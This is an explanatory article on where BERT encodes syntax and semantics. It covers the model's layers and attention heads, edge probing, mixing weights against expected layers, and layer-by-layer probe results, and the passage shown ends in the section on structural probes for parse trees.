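# Where BERT encodes syntax and semantics, and what its attention heads encode

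## What are BERT's layers and attention heads, and what is claimed about them?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that researchers at Google published in October 2018. It turns each word of a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the word and the text around it. Other software then uses those vectors to classify film reviews, find the answer to a question in a document or pick out names. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported record results on eleven language tasks, and many researchers then investigated why the model worked so well. Within two years, *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use it to study where a network encodes grammar. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) focuses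 its task experiments on BERT partly because most earlier work on layers also focused on it.

Two claims about how BERT represents language became standard. One is that basic syntax appears in the network's lower layers and high-level semantics in its higher layers. The other is that most attention heads, the units that pass information between words, do not directly encode any nontrivial linguistic information.

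### Words in, vectors out

BERT works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 "word pieces". A common word such as "studio" is one token, while "embeddings" splits into four. About 8% of words split this way in the newspaper text analysed in *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). Every input also contains special tokens that are not words. CLS (for classification) opens the input, and SEP (for separator) closes each stretch of text in it. Papers usually write them as [CLS] and [SEP].

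For each token, BERT adds up three learned vectors: one for the word piece, one for its position, and one that records whether it belongs to the first or the second text in the input. The sum is the input embedding, or layer 0. It does not depend on the neighbouring words, so "bank" has the same word-piece vector whether the text is about a river or a loan.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned parameters. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each (144 in total), vectors of 768 numbers, and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, vectors of 1,024 numbers, and 340 million parameters. A "higher" layer is one nearer the output. The vector that a layer produces for a token is called the token's hidden representation at that layer.

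### Inside one layer

BERT's layers use the Transformer design from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per token. It has an attention step and a feed-forward step, and only the attention step moves information between tokens.

Take a single head. It multiplies the vector of each token *i* by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. To update token *i*, the head compares its query with the key of every token *j* in the input, its own included, and turns the comparisons into shares:

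$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})} \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, which is 64 in BERT-base. The formula on the left is a softmax, which makes the shares $\alpha_{ij}$, called attention weights, positive and makes them add up to 1 for each token *i*. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that long vectors give very large products, which would make the softmax put nearly all the weight on one token and cause training to stall. The formula on the right uses the weights to mix the value vectors into the head's output for token *i*.

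Suppose the input were only "Disney said it", and for the token "it" the scaled products were 2 for "Disney", 1 for "said" and 0 for "it". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of the mixture comes from the value vector of "Disney". All the weights one head produces for one input form a square table called the attention map.

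The twelve heads of a layer run side by side, each with its own matrices. The layer joins their outputs end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, and multiplies the result by a further learned matrix. It then adds the product to the vector that came in (this is the skip connection) and rescales the sum. The feed-forward step treats each token on its own:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

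The feed-forward network widens the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth function called GELU that brings negative numbers close to zero, and shrinks the result back to 768. Another skip connection and rescaling finish the layer.

An attention map and a set of hidden representations are different objects. For an input of eight tokens, the map holds 64 shares, which record how much of each token went into the mixture but not what the value vectors contained. The hidden representations of the same tokens hold more than 6,000 numbers. The skip connection can carry the information that "sold" is a verb from layer 3 to layer 7 without any head moving it. A classifier could then find that information in the vectors at layer 7 even though no attention map from those layers showed it.

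Conversely, a head's attention map may reliably link objects to their verbs, but the head's output is a sum that doesn't record where its parts came from. One could recompute the map from the vectors of the layer below using the head's own matrices, but a classifier given only the vectors would have to learn those matrices anew. So Rogers and colleagues do not contradict themselves when they conclude that syntactic structure is not directly encoded in attention weights and, a few lines later, that researchers can recover it from token representations.

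### Training

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on two tasks that need no human labels. For the main one, they picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict each original token from the final vector at its position. They replaced the token with a placeholder in 80% of these cases and with a random token in 10%, and left it unchanged in the other 10%. They didn't always use the placeholder because it never occurs once the model is in use. Because the task is to fill gaps, the model can use words on both sides of the gap, whereas OpenAI's GPT, from the same year, let each token draw only on the tokens to its left.

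The other task was next-sentence prediction. The model received two passages and had to predict, from the final CLS vector, whether the second followed the first in the original document. It did in half the cases, and in the rest it was a random passage from the corpus. BERT got 97% to 98% of these right. The training text was about 3.3 billion words, 800 million from books and the rest from English Wikipedia, and none of it was annotated for grammar. Any grammar that researchers find in the pre-trained model is therefore a by-product of training on these two tasks.

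Fine-tuning is further training on one particular task. Researchers add a small output layer to the pre-trained network and adjust all the parameters on labelled examples, which took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on a single specialised processor. Fine-tuning produces a separate model for each task, so a finding about attention "in BERT" may concern either the pre-trained network or one of the fine-tuned models.

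### Syntax and semantics in one sentence

Both claims rely on a set of linguistic labels. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) defines the relevant ones, and the sentence "Disney said it sold the studio" can illustrate them all.

| Level | What it labels | In the example | Usual side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | the kind of word | "sold" is a verb, "studio" a noun | syntax |
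| Constituents | phrases and their types | "the studio" is a noun phrase, "sold the studio" a verb phrase | syntax |
| Dependencies | the grammatical link between two words | "it" is the subject of "sold", "studio" its object | syntax |
| Entity type | the sort of thing a name refers to | "Disney" is an organisation | semantics |
| Semantic roles | who did what to whom | "it" is the seller, "the studio" the thing sold | semantics, close to syntax |
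| Coreference | expressions that refer to the same thing | "it" and "Disney" | semantics |

In a dependency, one word depends on another, which is called its syntactic head. In the example, "sold" is the head of "studio". Syntactic heads are unrelated to attention heads. Dependencies and semantic roles look alike in the example, but they differ in "The studio was sold by Disney", where "studio" is the subject but is still the thing sold.

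Older language software handled these levels in sequence, with each program working on the output of the one before. The traditional order was part-of-speech tagging, parsing (constituents and dependencies), named entities, semantic roles and coreference. This sequence is called the classical natural language processing (NLP) pipeline.

Linguists disagree about where syntax ends. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) note in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* that the generative tradition going back to Chomsky treats syntax as autonomous, while functionalists hold that syntax and semantics are thoroughly entangled. Semantic roles are the obvious border case, and some seem closer to syntax than others. Tenney, Xia and colleagues measured how much a classifier gained from the sentence context that ELMo, a predecessor of BERT, supplies. The gain was 19.0 points out of 100 for core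 roles, such as the seller and the thing sold, and 8.8 for looser roles, such as purpose or cause. Their syntactic tasks typically showed large gains, and they note that core roles are known to depend closely on syntax.

The labels also vary from paper to paper. Tenney, Xia and colleagues call part-of-speech tagging a syntactic task, whereas *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) classes it as a surface feature, a level below syntax. The semantic tasks in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* are judging whether a text is positive or negative and answering questions about it, which are very different from working out what a word like "it" refers to. Two papers can therefore both place semantics in the upper layers after measuring quite different things.

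### What a probe is

Most of the evidence about layers comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors of a finished model, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the general scheme. One freezes the model so that its parameters no longer change, runs annotated sentences through it and collects the vectors at some layer *l*. One then trains a classifier *g* to predict the annotation *z* from those vectors,

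$$g : f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the representation of the input *x* at layer *l* and $\hat{z}$ is the predicted label. Finally one tests *g* on sentences it has not met. To find out whether layer 3 of BERT separates nouns from verbs, one trains a part-of-speech probe on layer 3. Doing this for every layer gives a profile of scores by depth.

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Many words have the same part of speech almost everywhere they appear, so even a probe restricted to layer 0, the input embeddings, does well. Tenney, Xia and colleagues report an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) of 88.4 for part of speech from BERT-base's input embeddings alone, against 96.7 from a mixture of all layers. For constituents, the scores are 68.4 and 86.7. Only the difference between the two scores on each task can come from the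 layers above the embeddings.

Researchers have taken good probe scores to mean that the representations are of high quality, that the information is readable, and even that the model uses it. Belinkov objects mainly to the last interpretation. The probe and the model are trained separately, so a successful probe shows a correlation between vectors and labels, but not whether the model uses the property in its own predictions. A powerful probe may also have memorised its training labels. A probe's failure is inconclusive too, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract.

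The same scheme works on attention weights, which one can feed to a classifier in place of vectors. With attention, a simpler option is to look at the map directly to see which word gets the largest weight.

### The claim about layers

The idea that higher layers of a network encode higher levels of syntax predates BERT by only months. *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2018) probed recurrent networks, which process a text one word after another. The probes predicted a word's part of speech and the labels of the phrases one, two and three levels above it in the parse tree. Accuracy generally peaked at higher layers for larger phrases. In a network trained to label semantic roles, it peaked at layer 1 for part of speech, layer 2 for the smallest phrase and layer 3 for the two larger ones. All four labels are syntactic, so these results don't show where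 semantics is encoded.

In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) compared where language models encode syntax and semantics. They trained models of three designs: recurrent, convolutional (each layer combines a fixed window of neighbouring words) and Transformer. Accuracy peaked at the first, second or third layer for part of speech, depending on the design, at the same layer or higher for phrase structure, and near the top for matching pronouns to nouns. The evidence for semantics was thin. It came from 904 sentences containing a pronoun, and the best layers found the right noun 52% to 57% of the time, compared with 47% for picking the first noun that matched the pronoun in number.

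In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) extended the question to BERT, covering every level in the table above and two more semantic tasks. They used edge probing, in which the probe receives only the vectors of the one or two spans it has to label. They write that "basic syntactic information appears earlier in the network" and place high-level semantics in the higher layers, but they hedge this claim with "it appears that" and call the work exploratory.

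Their abstract makes the stronger claim that BERT represents the steps of the classical pipeline in a "localizable way" and in the expected order: tagging, parsing, named entities, semantic roles, coreference. The results section gives the same order but leaves out named entities. The omission is somewhat justified, because the probe could already determine many entity labels at layer 1. Entity type is a semantic label on most accounts, so the rule that syntax comes before semantics had an exception from the start.

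Tenney, Das and Pavlick also stress that the order holds on average and can fail in individual sentences. They found syntactic information concentrated in a few layers but semantic information spread across nearly the whole network, which doesn't fit well with the short version of their claim, that semantics is in the higher layers.

Other papers nonetheless repeat the simplified account, in which syntax comes before semantics. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* assigns surface features to layers 1 to 5, the consolidation of syntax and local meaning to layers 6 to 9, and abstract semantics to layers 10 to 12. It takes its own measurements at layer 8 because of this division. Acevedo and colleagues describe syntax followed by semantics as the "emergent consensus" about language models generally.

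### The claim about attention heads

Vaswani and colleagues wrote that many attention heads in their original Transformer seemed to behave in ways related to the syntactic and semantic structure of sentences. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) were less optimistic in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. They sorted BERT's attention maps into five patterns by shape and thought only one was likely to reflect linguistic structure. The standard wording of this view comes from a survey a year later by Rogers and two colleagues, all of whom had worked on the 2019 study. They write that "most self-attention heads do not directly encode any non-trivial linguistic information", adding "at least when fine-tuned on GLUE".

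In this claim, "directly" refers only to attention weights, so hidden representations could still contain a lot of grammatical information, and the claim about layers could still hold. "Non-trivial" excludes attention to adjacent words or special tokens. "Most" allows for a minority of exceptions, and the same survey reports heads that specialise in particular grammatical relations.

The qualification at the end is easy to omit but probably matters most. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled the benchmark *GLUE* from nine English tasks, each requiring a judgement about a sentence or a pair of sentences. One is to tell whether a film review is positive, another is to tell whether two Quora questions mean the same, and several are to tell whether one sentence follows from another. Only CoLA, in which a system must tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, tests grammar directly.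 Kovaleva and colleagues left CoLA out, citing low human scores and problems with the underlying method, and they also left out a small pronoun-resolution task. The remaining seven tasks reward comparing and classifying sentences, and a model can partly succeed at them by matching words.

Heads fine-tuned on a grammatical task might look different. According to a footnote in Rogers and colleagues' paper, Kondratyuk and Straka fine-tuned BERT on Universal Dependencies, a collection of parsed sentences, and suggested that the fine-tuned model produces syntactically meaningful attention patterns, but they did not evaluate this quantitatively.

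## How was syntax placed in lower layers and semantics in higher ones?

The claim that BERT encodes syntax in lower layers and semantics in higher ones rests mainly on one experiment. Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained probes for eight linguistic tasks on BERT-base and BERT-large, and summarized the results for each task as two layer numbers, so that they could order the tasks from lower to higher layers. They froze BERT so that the results would describe its pre-trained representations, since further training could have changed those representations to suit the probes' tasks.

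### Eight tasks in one format

They used edge probing, a format that Tenney, Xia and colleagues developed to test very different kinds of annotation with one probe design and one score. Edge probing treats every annotation as a label on one or two spans of text. For the semantic roles in "Disney said it sold the studio", one example consists of the spans "sold" and "the studio", with the label for the thing sold. The probe receives only BERT's vectors for those three words, so if it predicts the right label when the words alone don't determine it, the vectors must contain information about the context.

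The small probe passes each vector through a learned projection and averages the results within each span using learned weights. It then concatenates the two averages and feeds them to a two-layer classifier, which gives every possible label its own probability. The score is micro-averaged F1, which pools the yes-or-no decisions on all labels before computing precision and recall.

Six of the eight tasks correspond to the six levels in the earlier table about Disney. The other two are semantic proto-roles and relation classification. In "Mary pushed John", semantic role labelling identifies Mary as the pusher, whereas the proto-role task covers properties such as whether Mary was aware of pushing. In relation classification, the probe predicts the real-world relation between two things, such as cause and effect between "pressure" and "burst" in "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure".

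The table gives each task's dataset and the F1 scores that Tenney, Xia and colleagues obtained from BERT-large.

| Task | Dataset | Layer 0 only | Layers 0 and 24 | All layers mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | OntoNotes 5.0 | 88.1 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | OntoNotes 5.0 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | English Web Treebank | 80.2 | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| Entity type | OntoNotes 5.0 | 91.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
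| Semantic roles | OntoNotes 5.0 | 76.5 | 88.2 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | OntoNotes 5.0 | 75.7 | 89.6 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles | SPR1, based on the Penn Treebank | 79.6 | 85.1 | 85.8 |
| Relations | SemEval 2010 Task 8 | 56.2 | 77.6 | 82.4 |

Each example includes the spans, so the probe doesn't have to find them. For dependencies, it receives a word and its syntactic head and only has to label the link between them. A real parser must first find the head, so this experiment tests only the labelling half of parsing.

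In the middle column of scores, which leaves out layers 1 to 23, constituents lose 6.9 points and coreference only 1.8, as one would expect if phrase structure were easiest to read somewhere below the top layer. But part of speech loses only 0.4. Layer 0 alone gives 88.1 on that task, so the other 8.4 points must come from layer 24. Information that becomes available early in BERT can evidently remain readable in the last layer, so "syntax is in the lower layers" can't mean that it is missing from the upper ones.

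### Mixing weights and the centre of gravity

The first of the two layer numbers comes from a probe with access to the whole network. For a task $\tau$, the probe's input for token *i* is a weighted sum of that token's vectors at all layers:

$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)} \qquad\qquad s_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(a_\tau)$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden representation of token *i* at layer $\ell$, and $\gamma_\tau$ is an overall scale. Training the probe also sets the numbers $a_\tau$, one per layer, and the softmax turns them into scalar mixing weights that sum to 1. The technique comes from ELMo and adds only 26 parameters to a probe on BERT-large. Each task uses one set of weights for all sentences.

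The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

Tenney, Das and Pavlick interpret a high value as a sign that higher layers capture the information needed for the task. But the weights also compensate for the length of the vectors. If the vectors at some layer were half as long, the probe would have to double their weight to get the same effect. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found that this matters a great deal in XLNet, a model related to BERT whose input embeddings (layer 0) are far shorter than its other vectors. A large weight on XLNet's layer 0 is therefore poor evidence that the layer holds much information. BERT's vectors have roughly the same length at every layer, so the distortion should be small, though Fayyaz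 and colleagues warn that even minor differences might affect the conclusions.

### Cumulative scores and the expected layer

Mixing weights show which layers a probe draws on when it has access to all of them, but not how many layers, counting from the bottom, it needs to predict the right label. Probing each layer separately wouldn't show this either, because information about a span may be spread over several layers and higher layers may discard some of it.

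Tenney, Das and Pavlick therefore trained a series of cumulative probes for each task. The first, $P_\tau^{(0)}$, has only the input embeddings. The next mixes layers 0 and 1, the one after that layers 0 to 2, and so on up to $P_\tau^{(L)}$, which has everything. For BERT-large this makes 25 probes per task, or 200 in all. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the difference that adding it makes to the F1 score:

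$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)})$$

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}$$

This is roughly the average layer at which the probe gets an example right, counting only examples that need at least one layer of context and that some layer resolves. The description is approximate because an F1 score is not an average over examples. The gains can also be negative. A new layer may add distracting features that make the probe overfit, and Tenney, Das and Pavlick saw scores fall this way in the last one or two layers.

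### Both numbers on an invented model

Suppose a model had four layers and that probing it for some task gave these results:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Score with all layers up to this one | 80 | 90 | 92 | 93 | 93 |
| Gain | – | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The centre of gravity is

$$0 \times 0.05 + 1 \times 0.10 + 2 \times 0.15 + 3 \times 0.40 + 4 \times 0.30 = 2.8$$

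and the expected layer is

$$\frac{1 \times 10 + 2 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 + 4 \times 0}{10 + 2 + 1 + 0} = \frac{17}{13} \approx 1.3$$

So the same task is near the bottom of the network by one measure and in its upper half by the other. They differ because a gain is credited to the first layer that makes a label predictable. Layer 1 raises the score by ten points, and the layers above it can be credited only for the cases that remain. The mixing weights don't favor the first such layer. Skip connections carry information upwards, so a probe with access to every layer can read layer 1's information from the vectors at layer 3, together with whatever layers 2 and 3 have added. Layer 3 can then receive 40% of the weight even though adding it raised the score by only one point.

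The expected layer also leaves out the 80 points already scored at layer 0, and small score changes in the top layers can shift it noticeably. If the last score were 92 instead of 93, the gain at layer 4 would be −1 and the expected layer would drop to 13/12, or about 1.1. The mixing weights and the gains also come from different data, since the weights are learned from the probe's training sentences and the gains are measured on sentences held out for evaluation.

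### The order of the tasks

In BERT-large, Tenney, Das and Pavlick found the same order from lower to higher layers on both measures: part of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The first three are syntactic and the last two semantic, which is why syntax came to be placed in lower layers and semantics in higher ones.

The two measures placed this progression in different parts of the network, much as in the invented model. For many tasks, the gains were highest in layers 1 to 7 of 24, while the mixing weights were highest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to shortcuts that use shallow statistics to guess many cases, even if the hard ones need many more layers. They also noticed that the largest weights tended to fall on or just after the highest layers that still improved the score. "Lower" is therefore relative, since a syntactic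 probe that draws mostly on the middle layers of BERT-large counts as low if the coreference probe draws on layers further up.

BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative height. A task that depended most on layer 16 of 24 in the large model would depend most on about layer 8 of 12 in the small one, so layer numbers don't carry over between the two. The paper calls this a "stretching effect". It suggests that training spreads the work over however many layers there are, because if each kind of label required a fixed number of processing steps, one would expect the same layer number in both models. In ELMo, which has only two recurrent layers above its word-level one, the first recurrent layer was the most informative for all the tasks, so syntax and semantics did not divide between the two.

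Simplified versions of this order sometimes add a stage at the start. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a "pipeline hypothesis" in which BERT recognises surface features first, then syntactic features, then semantic ones. But none of the eight tasks tests a surface feature such as sentence length, unless part of speech counts as one, so the surface stage must come mostly from other work.

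### Concentrated syntax and diffuse semantics

An average layer number doesn't show how widely the underlying values are spread. In the invented model, equal weights of 0.2 on all five layers would give a centre of gravity of 2, and so would putting the whole weight on layer 2. Tenney, Das and Pavlick therefore also measured how far each set of weights or gains departs from an even spread. For the mixing weights, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution:

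$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} \ln\!\big((L+1)\, s^{(\ell)}\big)$$

This is 0 when all layers have equal weight. In a model with layers 0 to 4, it reaches ln 5, or about 1.61, when one layer has all the weight. The weights in the invented example give about 0.22, so they are fairly spread out even though layer 3 has the largest share.

In BERT, the mixing weights for syntactic tasks were generally concentrated on a few layers, while those for semantic tasks were spread more evenly. The weights for relations and proto-roles were the most even, close to uniform, and the examples of these tasks that needed context became predictable gradually over nearly all the layers.

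Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of exactly 12, so a task with nearly uniform weights must end up near the middle of BERT-large, however semantic it is. This probably explains much of the result in Niu, Lu and Penn's (2022) *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, which reanalysed all eight tasks and found that the expected layer correlates with the pipeline order at 0.93, but the centre of gravity at only 0.32. A high expected layer, in turn, may mean that the information arrives gradually throughout the network rather than near the top. Equal gains at layers 1 to 24 would give an expected layer of 12.5, which is late compared with a task that makes most of its gains in layers 1 to 7.

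The order reported in the results includes only two of the five semantic tasks, semantic roles and coreference. It omits named entities, relations and proto-roles. Since semantic roles are on the border between syntax and semantics, much of the evidence that semantics in particular belongs in higher layers comes from coreference.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick leave open why semantic information was so diffuse. BERT may have difficulty representing the right abstractions, or semantics may be inherently harder to localise. The scores in the table of tasks suggest that the explanation could differ from task to task. For proto-roles, mixing all the layers gains only 6.2 points over the input embeddings, so there isn't much information to localise. The gain averages about a quarter of a point per layer, while the 95% confidence interval on the score itself is about one point either way. The difference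 between neighbouring probes is probably more stable than that interval suggests, because they label the same examples.

Context helps relation classification more than any of the other seven tasks, adding 26.2 points, yet the relevant information is spread across many layers. Tenney, Xia and colleagues noticed that a single word elsewhere in the sentence, such as "caused", often reveals the relation. Adding a simple list of the sentence's words to a probe that otherwise had no context captured more than 70% of ELMo's improvement. If vectors at many layers contain traces of the surrounding words, the information could be spread out for reasons that have little to do with how BERT represents meaning.

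### Where named entities fit

The scores help explain why named entities are hard to place at a single point in the order. Names are often recognisable from the words alone. Layer 0 of BERT-large already scores 91.8 on entity types, and all the other layers together add only 4.7 points. Many of the remaining examples become predictable at layer 1, which makes the expected layer low. But small improvements continue well into the higher layers, and the mixing weights favour those layers only weakly. Tenney, Das and Pavlick suggest that the later improvements may reflect finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organisation or a "geopolitical entity" (a place such as a city or country).

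### Two sentences, layer by layer

Averages over a dataset can also hide what happens in a particular sentence, so Tenney, Das and Pavlick compared the predictions of the cumulative probes for BERT-base from layer to layer on individual sentences. They used the OntoNotes development set, which has annotations for five of the tasks. Most of these annotations were uninteresting, since 89% of the part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. They therefore looked for ambiguous sentences, which they defined as those with more than one annotation for which no label had an average probability above 0.7 across the layers.

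One such sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". It is about baseball, "smoked" means "beat", and Toronto is a team. The text is in lower case because the versions of BERT in this experiment ignore capital letters. At first, the entity probe labelled "toronto" as a geopolitical entity, meaning the city. According to Tenney, Das and Pavlick's poster on the work, the semantic-role probe identified "toronto" as the thing smoked by layer 2 or 3, and the entity label changed from the city to an organisation, which is correct, over layers 3 to 7. The role was therefore clear before the entity type, whereas the classical pipeline would have finished labelling named entities before it started on semantic roles.

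The other sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where China Today is a television network. Probes limited to the lowest layers labelled "today" as a common noun, a date and an indication of time, as if China had blacked out the interview that day. The part of speech changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changed from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The role of agent, the one doing the blacking out, became a candidate in layers 6 to 9. Later layers therefore corrected all three early labels, and the corrections followed the pipeline order of part of speech, entity type and then role.

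The paper's appendix has a clearer departure from the order, in a sentence where "today" is the name of a television show. The probes first labelled it as a date and a common noun. By layer 4, the entity label had changed to "work of art", and the labels for the phrase type and the part of speech changed only after that. Coreference, the last task in the average order, is sometimes the easiest. In one example, the probe correctly linked "him" with "the hurt man" at layer 0, from the embeddings alone. Another example followed the usual order. The probes identified "to help him" as a purpose in layers 5 to 7, and determined at layer 8 that "him" and "he" referred to different people.

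Tenney, Das and Pavlick take these cases as evidence that BERT uses high-level information to revise low-level decisions. That goes somewhat beyond the traces, which only show that one label settled before another changed. Separate probes produced the two labels, and the word "playoffs" could have helped with both the role of "toronto" and its entity type without either depending on the other. They also trained a new probe for each layer, so part of a change between layers may come from the probes rather than BERT. They say that individual examples often depart from the pipeline order, but they give no count, and their selection method favours ambiguous sentences. The traces do establish that single sentences can follow quite different orders even when the average order is consistent.

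Tenney, Das and Pavlick acknowledge, as Belinkov later did, that neither a probe's success nor its failure is conclusive. They recommend combining probes with behavioural studies, in which researchers give a model controlled test sentences and analyse its errors.

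## Do other ways of measuring find the same order?

Tenney, Das and Pavlick condensed each task into two average layer numbers, so the order they found may come partly from the averaging. Other researchers scored BERT's layers separately, reconstructed whole parse trees from single layers, or connected intermediate layers to BERT's own word predictor. With most of these methods, syntax is easiest to read near the middle of the network. The results for semantics are less consistent, partly because "semantics" covers very different tasks.

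### Scoring one layer at a time

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), Liu, Gardner and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on every layer of BERT for each of seventeen tasks. A linear probe can only multiply the numbers in a vector by learned weights and add up the results, so a high score at a layer means the information is easy to read there. For tasks about two words, the probe received both words' vectors and their element-by-element product.

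The table shows ten of the tasks for BERT-base. Its last column gives the share of the probe's total improvement over layer 0 that is already present at layer 2. For part of speech, that is 5.8 of 7.0 points.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Best score | Best layer | Improvement made by layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic tags (word-meaning categories) | 82.3 | 92.2 | 93.7 | 6 | 87% |
| Part of speech | 90.0 | 95.8 | 97.0 | 6 | 83% |
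| Chunks (short, flat phrases) | 69.9 | 86.6 | 92.6 | 7 | 74% |
| Dependencies: naming the link | 83.5 | 91.9 | 95.9 | 8 | 68% |
| Named entities | 53.5 | 71.1 | 82.7 | 9 | 60% |
| Phrase three levels above a word | 46.1 | 57.8 | 66.7 | 8 | 57% |
| Semantic dependencies: naming the link | 80.4 | 87.5 | 93.2 | 8 | 55% |
| Factuality (whether an event happened) | 52.7 | 64.9 | 75.1 | 9 and 11 | 54% |
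| Dependencies: finding the link | 83.0 | 84.0 | 88.8 | 9 | 17% |
| Coreference | 74.9 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 11 | 13% |

Part-of-speech tagging and chunking are among the most basic syntactic tasks, yet their probe scores peak at layers 6 and 7 of 12. The table therefore contradicts the claim that syntax is best read from the lowest layers. But the same probes make most of their gains by layer 2. The expected layer reflects these early gains, whereas the peak is the layer where the last small gain occurs. The same scores can thus place part of speech in the lower layers, if summarized by expected layer, or in the middle layers, if summarized by peak.

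Two rows don't fit the pipeline order. Semantic tags, which separate word meanings that share a part of speech, appear as early as part of speech. Finding a dependency also comes much later than naming its type. Liu and colleagues tested finding by giving the probe a word paired with either its true syntactic head or a random other word from the sentence, and asking whether the two were linked. Layer 2 provides only 17% of the eventual improvement on this task, compared with 68% for naming the link. Tenney, Das and Pavlick tested only naming, so their placement of dependencies probably makes parsing look earlier than it is.

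The peaks in BERT-base are less informative than they seem, because its part-of-speech scores differ by less than 0.6 points across layers 4 to 11 and its coreference score improves by only two points over the whole model. BERT-large separates the two tasks more clearly. Its coreference score rises from 75.2 at layer 16 to 81.1 at layer 21, while its part-of-speech score peaks at layers 13 and 14 and then declines.

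That decline is steep near the top. At layer 24 the linear probe scores 92.6 on part of speech, no better than at layer 1. The edge probes lost only 0.4 points on this task when restricted to layers 0 and 24. They were more powerful and also had access to the input embeddings, so the information may well survive in the top layer in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the top layers specialise in prediction, and that they hold some high-level semantics because it happens to help with the training task. Coreference information, for instance, should help BERT fill in a missing pronoun. But the researchers could test the specialisation only on versions of ELMo, because the code for training BERT was not public.

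### Parse trees as distances

Labelling words and links one by one doesn't show whether BERT represents a sentence's structure as a whole. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for entire parse trees in the geometry of BERT's word vectors.

Their probe relies on the distance between two words in the tree, which is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates it with "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are neighbours in the text but four links apart in the tree. A single link joins "chef" and "was", despite the five words between them, because the chef was out of food. Anyone who knows all the pairwise distances can redraw the tree by connecting the words at distance 1.

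BERT's vectors hold much besides syntax, so the raw distances between them needn't match the tree. The structural probe therefore learns a matrix *B*, which maps each vector $h_i$ into a new space, and measures squared distance there:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\!\top} \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts *B* until these values come as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T$ in sentences that linguists have parsed:

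$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \Big|$$

The inner sum covers all pairs of words in a sentence *s*, and dividing by the squared length $|s|^2$ stops long sentences from dominating. Each layer has one matrix, shared by all sentences. For a new sentence, an algorithm joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance.

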